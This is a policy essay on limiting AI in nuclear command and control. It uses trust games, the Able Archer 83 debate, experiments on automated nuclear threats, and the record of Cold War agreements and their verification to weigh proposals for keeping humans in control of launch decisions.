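Accurate information can also mislead when two countries interpret it differently. Zatsepina argues that governments will design AI tools around their own idea of deterrence, and that these tools may misread signals from a country that understands deterrence differently. To prevent this, officials would have to explain what they think their systems are for, not just list them. There is no public case of an AI system making this mistake.

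### How much trust restraint requires

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd defined trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A simple game shows how much trust two rivals might need. Each government chooses either to keep slow human checks in its warning system (restraint) or to automate them for speed. The numbers are invented and show how much the government making the choice values each outcome.

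| | Rival shows restraint | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Government shows restraint** | 4 | 0 |
| **Government automates** | 3 | 2 |

Both governments prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, so theorists call this an assurance game. But restraint is risky, because a government that shows it alone gets nothing. If the rival will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and automating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two governments that are each 60% sure the other will show restraint will both automate and get 2 each instead of 4. If talks raised their confidence to 70%, both would show restraint.

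Besides building trust through diplomacy, governments could reduce how much trust they need by making their forces safer, for example by hiding missiles better. If a country's forces were safe enough that being the only one to show restraint was worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from two-thirds to one-half.

Now suppose that automating while the rival shows restraint is worth 5 instead of 3. Automating is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at every value of *p*. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint would automate, because 5 is more than 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of understanding solves it. The governments would need an outside reason to keep their word, such as penalties or the prospect of future dealings.

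Nobody knows whether a nuclear power would be better off automating its nuclear systems alone than if every power held back. It may be if automation gives a real military advantage, but it may be no better off, or even worse off, if automation mostly adds new ways for a warning system to fail. Governments could therefore benefit from understanding the technology as well as each other, since a general who learns how often the software fails may no longer want to be the only one to have it.

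### Able Archer 83

The nuclear misunderstanding that historians cite most often is Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983 to rehearse the release of nuclear weapons. In the exercise's scenario, Soviet troops invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then entered West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO responded with nuclear strikes on Eastern Europe. According to many books, Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first. If this is true, a misunderstanding nearly caused a nuclear war.

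Much of this account comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He remembered a telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November reporting an alert at American bases, and concluded that Moscow feared the countdown to a first strike had begun.

The National Security Archive (2025) has published American records that support him. Leonard Perroots, who had been in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, wrote in 1989 that a Soviet air army had gone on an alert that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. After more than 75 interviews, a presidential advisory board reported in 1990 that it had "little doubt" the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and judged that some of their forces had apparently prepared to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike. The Archive also cites a complaint in a Soviet General Staff article from February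 1984 that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell from preparations for real aggression. In 2025 the State Department removed Perroots's memo and related records, 15 pages in all, from its official history of the period.

The historian Simon Miles gives a different account in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), based on archives from the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. East German officers knew the exercise script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about the exercise. The Soviet leadership met on 15 November and discussed domestic business. The Soviet-bloc alert ended on 9 November, the day the NATO script moved to nuclear weapons, which suggests that the bloc did not expect a real strike.

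In a reply to the Perroots memo, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) argues that the memo shows some aircraft were on alert carrying a jamming device, but does not prove that anyone had loaded live nuclear weapons. Miles also cites a 1984 American intelligence estimate, according to which Moscow would have alerted far more than a few air units if it had expected an attack.

Miles is more convincing about the Soviet leadership because his sources come from the Soviet side, and the dispute is about what that side believed. But the KGB's archives remain closed, and many of his Soviet witnesses were retired officials recalling events years later. His evidence also does not rule out danger below the leadership. Perroots decided not to raise the alert level of American forces in response to the Soviet alert. If he had raised it, each side might have reacted to the other's precautions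 even though neither leadership expected a war.

If Miles is right, the case still supports the argument for understanding, since Soviet commanders stayed calm partly because they knew a great deal about NATO. East Germany had a spy at NATO headquarters, and Soviet officers monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire. They had also watched similar exercises in earlier years. NATO had shared little of this knowledge willingly, although Washington did keep President Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal. Much of the understanding that a treaty would aim to provide came from spying.

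Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's account but doubts that the exercise was a good test of nuclear stability, because it was familiar and so unlikely to start a war. He suggests that the satellite false alarm of September 1983 is more informative. According to Miles, the Soviet General Staff immediately accepted Petrov's judgement that the alarm was false. That response fits the first row of the alarm table better than the last.

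According to Torigian, the scare also affected American policy, because Reagan's belief that the Soviets had been afraid helped lead him to seek a steadier relationship with Moscow. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them nobody intended to do so. His national security adviser later recalled that Reagan was more sceptical and suspected Moscow might be faking its fear. If the diary reflects his views more accurately, Reagan improved relations partly because of a mistaken belief about the Soviets.

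The case also shows that collecting more information does not guarantee understanding. The KGB was developing RYaN, a project that used computers to help detect preparations for a nuclear attack. It eventually had 292 indicators, including full car parks at government buildings, blood drives and museums moving their collections to safety. KGB officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. The American advisory board thought anxious leaders and alarming reports had reinforced each other. Miles replies that RYaN was still a research project in 1983 and that intelligence professionals did not take it seriously. A modern AI system that searched far more data for signs of war could have the same flaw, and officials might trust it more.

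### Whether a rival should be kept guessing

Some strategists think some uncertainty is useful. An opponent who does not know exactly what would provoke a nuclear response may stay well away from anything that could. A government that fully explained its systems might show how far an opponent could safely go. Schelling described the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government deliberately takes steps that could lead to a war it would never choose to start.

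One reply is that a government can refuse to say when it would use nuclear weapons while stating plainly that no computer can order their use. Vagueness also has dangers. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2000 that a U.S. president who hints at nuclear retaliation may later feel obliged to carry it out to protect the country's reputation.

But a government that wants to frighten its rival might prefer to announce that a computer *can* order a launch. *Out of the Loop* (2025), later published in a journal as *Delegating Destruction* (2026), describes experiments in which Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether this would work. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one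 version, people control the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the British public each read one version. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did. They were also less willing to defy the threat, with 20% strongly opposed to doing so, compared with 11% of the other group. Even so, at least 42% of each group supported military action.

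The automated version in this experiment stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that line, and its counterpart in the other version, for a second experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Participants again found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

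In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz presented 117 members of the British Parliament with two versions of a Russian nuclear threat, one automated and one not. The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both cases, but their support for defying the threat was about nine points lower when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, or thought that backing down from a machine would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

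There is fairly good evidence that automation makes nuclear threats more credible to the public, but no evidence that it does so for politicians. The politicians' greater willingness to back down is more worrying, but that finding comes from a small sample in which every MP saw both versions and could compare them. Survey respondents also don't face the pressure from allies and generals that they would in a real crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz strongly advise against building such systems.

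In every version of the experiments, participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat was real. This complicates the case for openness, which calms a rival only when what it reveals is reassuring. An automated threat cannot work unless the target knows about it, so a government using one would want its rival to understand the system very well, and that understanding would increase the rival's fear. In the two public experiments, people also thought an accidental launch more likely when the system was automated.

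### Promises, secrets and hostile aims

A promise of restraint may do little to reassure a rival. In the trust game, a government that plans to automate gets 3 if its rival shows restraint and 2 if the rival does not. It therefore has reason to promise restraint, just as an honest government does, so the rival cannot use the promise to tell the two apart. Saltini argues that even if the whole P5 declared that humans would have the final say, there would be no simple way to check.

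Kydd argues that governments can build trust by taking steps that an untrustworthy government would find too harmful to its own interests. His main example is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A government planning to attack Western Europe would have been very unlikely to do this.

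Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is trustworthy. If the rival then does something that every trustworthy government would do but only a quarter of untrustworthy ones would, the government should raise its estimate to 80%, above the two-thirds required in the trust game. A promise that any government would make would leave the estimate at 50%.

*What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) proposes talks among all the nuclear-armed states about how each sees the role of AI in its forces. Messmer suggests that if a joint declaration is too difficult, leaders could each declare that they will not use AI in launch decisions. By Kydd's reasoning, such declarations would do little on their own. The talks could still help if officials explained their systems in enough detail that other states could recognize a false account from intelligence they already had.

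Detailed disclosures can help an enemy. A country that learned how a rival's warning model recognised missiles might learn to fool it. Governments could instead describe their safeguards and keep the code and training data secret. For example, a government could say that a person must confirm every warning and that two separate kinds of sensor must agree. But an attacker could learn even from this that blinding one kind of sensor could delay a response. Equal disclosure would put countries with small arsenals at the greatest risk, because they depend on hiding what they have.

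Finally, a government might learn that its rival is as hostile as it feared, a possibility Jervis took seriously. Concessions can calm a frightened country but encourage an aggressive one, as Britain and France found with Germany in the 1930s, and it can be hard to tell at the time which kind of country a rival is. In the alarm example, a government that discovered real plans for an attack would be right to raise its estimate of the likelihood of one, and would then be more likely to believe a false alarm.

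Understanding could still help, because a rival can be hostile without intending to start a war. A record Miles found in the East German archives shows that in July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the chief of East Germany's secret police that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought the Americans wanted military superiority to get their way without fighting. Andropov distrusted Washington deeply, but a leader who held his view would have had good reason to doubt a sudden report of incoming missiles.

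## What Cold War agreements limited, and how they were checked

Soviet officers got much of what they knew about NATO in 1983 from spies, but by then the two superpowers had also spent twenty years agreeing on lawful ways to inform and restrain each other. Some of those agreements are still in force, and others collapsed or never took effect. They matter for a treaty on AI mainly because of how each government checked the other's compliance, which usually depended on being able to see a missile, a ship or a building.

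### Channels for messages

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link for emergencies. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, required each government to keep the link running on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The link was a telegraph line with a radio circuit as backup, and each side wrote in its own language. The United States sold the Soviet Union the encoding machines for the Moscow end, because the link was useful only if it worked for both sides.

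US and Soviet leaders first used their hotline in 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. A hotline needs almost no verification, since a test message shows whether it works, but a working hotline may still go unused. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace before crashing. The two countries had hotlines, but India did not use them to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later, as Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Miscalculation*.

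In 1987 the superpowers added a channel for officials, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, with one in the U.S. State Department and one in the Soviet Defence Ministry. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted the two sides to use the centres to discuss nuclear doctrine and handle incidents, but the governments agreed to a narrower role. The centres exchange the notices that other agreements require and have no crisis-management role, according to the State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. Either side may also send other messages as a gesture of goodwill.

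That option proved useful on 11 September 2001. American forces had moved to DEFCON 3, a raised state of alert, and the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, contrast this with a scare in 1995. Norwegian scientists had told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the crews of Russia's warning system. After they detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch.

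Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. This is plausible, though they concede there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented a nuclear war. Gottemoeller was also the chief American negotiator of New START, which relied on the centres. Norway followed the agreed procedure, but the warning crews were still not informed. A notice about new AI warning software could fail in the same way if it stopped at a foreign ministry.

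The centres also carry notices of missile tests. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of a long-range missile from land or from a submarine, including the date, the launch area and the impact area. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* explains that earlier agreements had left gaps. One covered only launches towards the other country, and another required warnings to ships and aircraft, but those warnings did not have to mention a missile. The negotiators left some room for secrecy. For a submarine launch, a government need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, and it decides how large an impact area to announce.

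Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption of the 1988 launch notification agreement, and Russia says it kept sending notices after it stopped implementing New START in 2023. Complying takes little effort, and a country would gain nothing by launching without notice because the other side's warning satellites would detect the launch anyway. If a country announced that it had retrained its warning software, its rival would have no comparable way to check.

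In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed on a more ambitious plan, a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from both countries' warning systems around the clock. It never opened, because the governments disagreed over missile defence and could not settle who would pay or be liable for accidents. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest notification agreements last and that broad, intrusive ones often fail. That is discouraging for efforts to reduce the risks of AI in early warning, because a shared centre could let a crew that doubted its own software compare an alarm with data from the other side's sensors, which would be unlikely to share the same fault.

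### Rules of conduct

The closest Cold War model for a promise to keep humans in control is Article 1 of the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, which grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Each side agreed to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its arrangements to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons (full text in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*). The agreement has no end date, and its wording is broad enough to cover a launch caused by faulty software. A clause on human control could copy Article 1 almost word for word, with each state promising to maintain arrangements that ensure people make every decision to use nuclear weapons.

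It would also copy the weakness of the phrase "as it deems necessary", which lets each government judge its own safeguards without having to explain them to the other. Russia could call Perimeter, its semi-automatic retaliation system, a safeguard against hasty launch, as the system's defenders already do.

The agreement also requires each side to tell the other at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. A government that discovered tampering with its warning model would therefore have to report it if it judged the tampering dangerous enough. The agreement does not provide for inspections. After the NORAD alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter about the danger of such errors, but the agreement gave him no right to learn how exercise software had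 entered a live warning system.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 had a better record, because each side could see whether the other was obeying it. Soviet and American ships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while flying dangerously low near the American carrier *Essex* off Norway. The agreement required crews to keep a safe distance. It also forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, according to *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016). The two navies ran the agreement themselves and met every year to review complaints.

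In April 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules of the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and the Americans went, though they skipped the lavish outings. Winkler (2022) recounts this in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* and quotes the navy secretary, John Lehman, who said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the meetings, "those practices stopped". Lehman added that the US Navy had changed how its own aircraft approached Soviet bombers. He had an interest in praising his service's agreement,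 but in describing that change he also admitted that the Soviet complaints had some merit.

Rules of this kind apply whether a sailor or a program steers the vessel. If a rule set a minimum distance between drones and another country's missile submarines, a submarine's escorts could see or hear a breach without knowing anything about the drone's code.

The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War was much more ambitious. President Nixon and Brezhnev promised to act to avoid military confrontations and to begin "urgent consultations" whenever a risk of nuclear conflict appeared. *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1974) has eight short articles and no means of checking compliance with any of them. Four months after the agreement was signed, during another Arab–Israeli war, Brezhnev suggested that the Soviet Union might send troops to the Middle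 East on its own. The United States moved its forces to DEFCON 3 without telling Moscow, expecting Soviet intelligence to notice. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the agreement, later wrote that it had achieved little. Washington wanted Moscow to worry in 1973, unlike in 2001, when it explained the same level of alert to reassure Moscow. A duty to consult is unlikely to change the behaviour of a government that wants to cause alarm.

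### Counting from space

SALT produced two agreements in 1972. An interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against them. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own monitoring systems ("national technical means"), chiefly satellites. The two sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them, and a permanent commission met to discuss suspicious activity.

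SALT capped missile silos and submarine launch tubes because satellites could count them. Satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on adding warheads by the thousand. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if it limited what was easiest to see, such as the number of data centres on military bases, while the software inside them took over more nuclear weapons tasks.

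The ABM Treaty also had to separate two uses of the same technology, as an AI treaty would. It allowed large radars that warn of an attack but banned using them to help guide interceptors defending a whole country. To keep the two uses apart, it required new warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia and pointing across Soviet territory. Moscow insisted that it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to tear it down.

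The check worked, although it took six years to settle a dispute about a building that everyone could see. Software that finds missile launchers is just as ambiguous, but it can run in any computer centre, so a rule about location would not work for it. The ABM Treaty ended because the United States no longer wanted it and withdrew in 2002. MP-IDSA's *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order* lists this as the first of several American withdrawals.

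A second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, had cleverer counting rules. Once a country had tested a missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several. Bombers equipped with long-range cruise missiles had to look different from those without them. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both sides broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

Its rule for missiles suggests a similar rule for AI, under which a type of weapon would count as automated once a country had tested it without a human in control. This might work for an uncrewed bomber or an underwater craft such as Poseidon, if outsiders could tell from the test that no one was controlling it. It would not work for software that advises a leader, because a government can test that indoors, where outsiders can't observe it.

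### Letting inspectors in

Moscow resisted inspection on its own soil for most of the Cold War but accepted it in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 while inspectors from the other side watched. A complete ban was easier to verify than a cap would have been, because inspectors who found a single missile after the deadline could establish a violation without counting the rest.

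The ban on the Soviet SS-20 missile was harder to check because the factory at Votkinsk that had assembled it went on making a permitted missile with a first stage much like the SS-20's. American inspectors lived near the factory, watched its gates and X-rayed some of the missile canisters as they left. They could tell the two missiles apart because their dimensions differed. It could be harder to distinguish a program that recommends a launch from one that can order it, since the two may differ by only a few lines of code and run on the same computer.

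The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing and then deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. The alleged violation began after the inspections had ended, so it is little evidence of how well they worked. But a treaty with no end date can remain in force after its means of verification expire, as this one did.

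START, signed in 1991, cut long-range weapons and allowed about a dozen kinds of inspection. Its rules on missile-test data are the closest Cold War parallel to sharing data from a computer system. A missile on a test flight broadcasts telemetry, which is measurements of its speed, acceleration and guidance. Each side gave the other access to the telemetry from its tests and, with a few exceptions, agreed not to encrypt it. According to Alberque and colleagues, the procedures included telling the other side the broadcast frequencies in advance.

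Nuclear rivals were thus willing to reveal how their most important weapons performed. In a treaty on AI, they might exchange records of how their warning software behaved in exercises. But each side could use its own radars and ships to track the other's missile tests and check whether the telemetry matched the flight. It could not observe an exercise inside a bunker this way, so the log files would need some other proof that they were genuine.

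START's inspections were far more intrusive than the joint warning centre would have been, yet the treaty ran for its full fifteen years and the centre never opened. Each government accepted foreign inspectors because it wanted proof that the other was cutting its forces. The conclusion that intrusive arrangements fail therefore applies better to notification systems than to arms control as a whole.

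### New START and its end

New START, the last of these treaties, entered into force in February 2011. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total (NTD, *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*, 2026). The countries had until February 2018 to come down to these limits (U.S. State Department, 2025).

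To check compliance with the treaty, each side used satellites to watch the other's bases and submarines. The two sides also exchanged data twice a year, gave each missile and bomber its own identifying number and sent more than 25,000 notifications through the risk reduction centres. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile, and their hosts opened its nose but kept the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them without learning their design. If the hosts said that a covered object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

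This compromise between proof and secrecy depended on warheads being solid, countable and radioactive. Inspectors could in principle use the same approach to confirm that a launch post has a crew, or that its equipment requires two people to turn keys, but not to find out how much a software recommendation had influenced the order the crew received.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty, including data exchanges, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. President Putin's conditions for returning were an end to American support for Ukraine and the inclusion of France and Britain in arms-control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. In June 2023 the United States retaliated by withholding telemetry and some notifications, including those on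 the locations of missiles and launchers, according to Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023).

After inspections at Russian bases ended, American officials soon became less certain whether Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. In January 2025 the State Department judged that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number.

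In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump said he wanted a new and better one. On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did, according to Liang (2026), *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. On 17 February a senior American official denied any informal agreement to keep the limits, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

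Russia stopped implementing New START's verification rules because of the war in Ukraine, not because the rules had failed technically. By the end, Russia and the United States also no longer agreed on which weapons and countries a treaty should cover. This weakens the claim, sometimes made by supporters of an AI treaty, that New START's collapse proves verification is not enough.

### Promises without verification

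Some of the largest nuclear reductions were made without a treaty. In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ground forces around the world and from surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives removed thousands of weapons from service within a few years, much faster than negotiators could have drafted a treaty.

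Nobody verified them, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised. The uncertainty has lasted, and in February 2026, according to Liang, an American under-secretary of state called Russia's larger stock of short-range weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". Even so, both governments took steps that were slow to reverse, such as dismantling warheads and emptying storage sites. A government could take a similar step with AI by removing a whole system from its nuclear forces, along with the cables and consoles that connect it.

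The agreements on where missiles are aimed are the closest precedent for a promise about software, and they are less encouraging. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that their countries would stop aiming long-range missiles at each other by the end of May. Clinton and President Jiang Zemin of China made a similar statement in June 1998. Crews carried out such promises by changing the target data in a missile's computer, for example to a point in the open ocean. They could restore the old targets within minutes, and no outsider could tell whether they had.

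These statements marked an improvement in relations and may have slightly reduced the harm an accidental launch could do, but they did nothing to prevent a deliberate attack. A promise to switch off an AI launch function would have the same flaw if the function stayed installed, because an officer could switch it on again during a crisis.

The most serious failure was the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military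 laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme, and Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

Biological research resembles military AI in some ways. The same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, the most dangerous work can fit in an ordinary building, and from outside it looks like legitimate science. But Soviet leaders evidently thought secret biological weapons would be useful, whereas it is hard to see what a leader would gain by secretly letting a machine decide on nuclear war. Secretly using AI to speed up warning or choose targets would be much more tempting, so a promise not to do that would need stronger checks.

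### Three nuclear peers

Nearly all of these agreements were between two countries with roughly equal forces. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that this model can work now that China is becoming a third nuclear peer. MP-IDSA, an Indian defence institute, estimates that China has about 600 warheads, up from about 200 in 2020, and expects it to soon match the roughly 1,500 that the United States and Russia each deploy.

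The objection is very strong for numerical limits. If three countries each deployed 1,550 warheads, each would face 3,100 held by the other two. A country that feared both rivals might want to match their combined total, but two of the three could both do that only if the third had no warheads. China also has little reason to accept a cap that would freeze it below the others, and it refuses to join disarmament talks until the United States and Russia have made cuts.

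A rule on human control avoids this numerical problem, since it would be the same for a country with 600 warheads as for one with 1,500. But a third party still makes trust harder. In the trust game described earlier, a government needed to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back before it would do so itself. Suppose it now faces two rivals, is 80% sure of each independently, and would be as badly exposed if either one automated. The chance that both will hold back is 64%, which is below the two-thirds threshold, so the government automates even though it would have held back with either rival alone.

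States seem to accept agreements on communication and accidents more readily than limits on their arsenals. Alberque and colleagues list seventeen hotlines worldwide, eighteen agreements on incidents at sea and four on nuclear accidents, including one between India and Pakistan. Among nuclear states, only the United States and Russia have ever agreed to cap their arsenals. China has several hotlines and has had a launch-notification agreement with Russia since 2009, so it does not object to such measures in principle.

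China has been much warier of the United States. It notified Washington before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in 2024, but reportedly gave little notice of a submarine missile test in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In September 2026, the two countries agreed to form a channel for AI incidents. It is similar to the hotlines because it has no verification or enforcement, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*.

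Perry World House is more hopeful about AI than about warheads, partly because much of the technology is commercial. Companies already publish some of their standards and testing methods, so governments could cite these in an agreement without exposing a secret programme. That would help them word a treaty, but it would not show whether a military follows the standards.

### What carries over to software

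| Feature | Cold War example | Use in a treaty on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct link between governments | Hotline, risk reduction centres | Works unchanged, if someone chooses to use it |
| Advance notice | Missile launches, 1988 | Works for tests of uncrewed weapons; outsiders cannot see a software update |
| Duty to prevent accidental use | Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Easy to extend to human control, but each state judges itself |
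| Rules for behaviour near the other side's forces | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Works for drones and uncrewed vessels, whatever controls them |
| Counting by satellite | Silos and submarine tubes | Works for vehicles and buildings; copies of a program leave nothing to count |
| Visible signs of a weapon's purpose | Position of warning radars | Possible for a crewed launch post; no known equivalent for code |
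| Inspection on site | INF, START, New START | Can confirm crews, keys and wiring, but not how far people rely on software |
| Shared test data | START telemetry | Possible with exercise records, if the other side can tell they are genuine |
| Removal of equipment | Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 | Possible for a whole system, and slow to reverse |
| Promise about a computer setting | Detargeting, 1994 and 1998 | Quick to agree, impossible to see and reversible in minutes |

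## What the proposed treaties would forbid and require

The narrowest proposal for limiting AI in nuclear forces would ban letting a machine decide to launch, and the widest would also change how quickly a country plans to fire its missiles. Most proposals come from researchers and campaigners, who list clauses in policy papers and speeches and leave the drafting to governments. According to SIPRI (2025), no international framework deals specifically with AI in nuclear weapons, and existing initiatives have focused on keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions.

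Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made an early call for talks. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), they urged Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss AI face to face that November. Each leader would explain how he judged the dangers and what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses. American and Chinese scientists would advise them, and later negotiations might create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kissinger and Allison asked whether AI might erode nuclear deterrence, but they wrote about AI in general and proposed no rule for nuclear weapons.

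Kissinger and Allison argued that no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. In 1946 the United States proposed handing its atomic weapons to a UN authority and forbidding every country to build its own, and the Soviet Union refused. Kissinger and Allison expected calls to pause or abolish AI to fail in the same way. Their claim is too sweeping if it covers deployment as well as development, since the ABM Treaty, which Kissinger helped negotiate, kept both superpowers from building nationwide missile defences for thirty years. But the claim does suggest that governments will more readily give up a particular use of AI than the technology itself.

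### What it means for a human to be in control

A human is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act until a person takes a deliberate step, such as entering a code. A human is "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person on the loop is distracted or dead, the launch goes ahead. These are the usual meanings, but *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that nuclear-armed states have not made clear what they mean by either phrase.

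"Meaningful human control" is a stricter standard that comes from talks on conventional autonomous weapons and has no agreed definition. Su and colleagues describe a UN summary of what states think a person would need: enough information about the weapon and the situation, and the ability to limit the weapon's targets, area and duration, change its mission, and interrupt it or switch it off. Some of these conditions do not carry over to nuclear weapons, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight.

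Keeping a human in the loop in nuclear command used to mean that people checked and analysed what the warning systems reported, dealt with technical faults and made the launch decision, according to the Arms Control Association. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* imagines a chain in which software does everything except the last step. The software interprets satellite and radar data as showing an attack under way, then sends the national leader a recommendation with a high confidence score. The government could truthfully say that it had kept its promise to leave the decision to a human, but the leader would know only what the software had supplied.

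The authority to reject a warning may give an officer little control if the officer can't check it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that warning software raises 100 false alarms over its lifetime, and compare two officers with the same authority to reject them. An officer who can check each alarm against a separate radar might reject 95. An officer who sees only the software's summary might reject ten on a hunch, and the other 90 would go up to the leader. The second officer would also reject about one real warning in ten, because the hunches have nothing to do with whether missiles are in the air.

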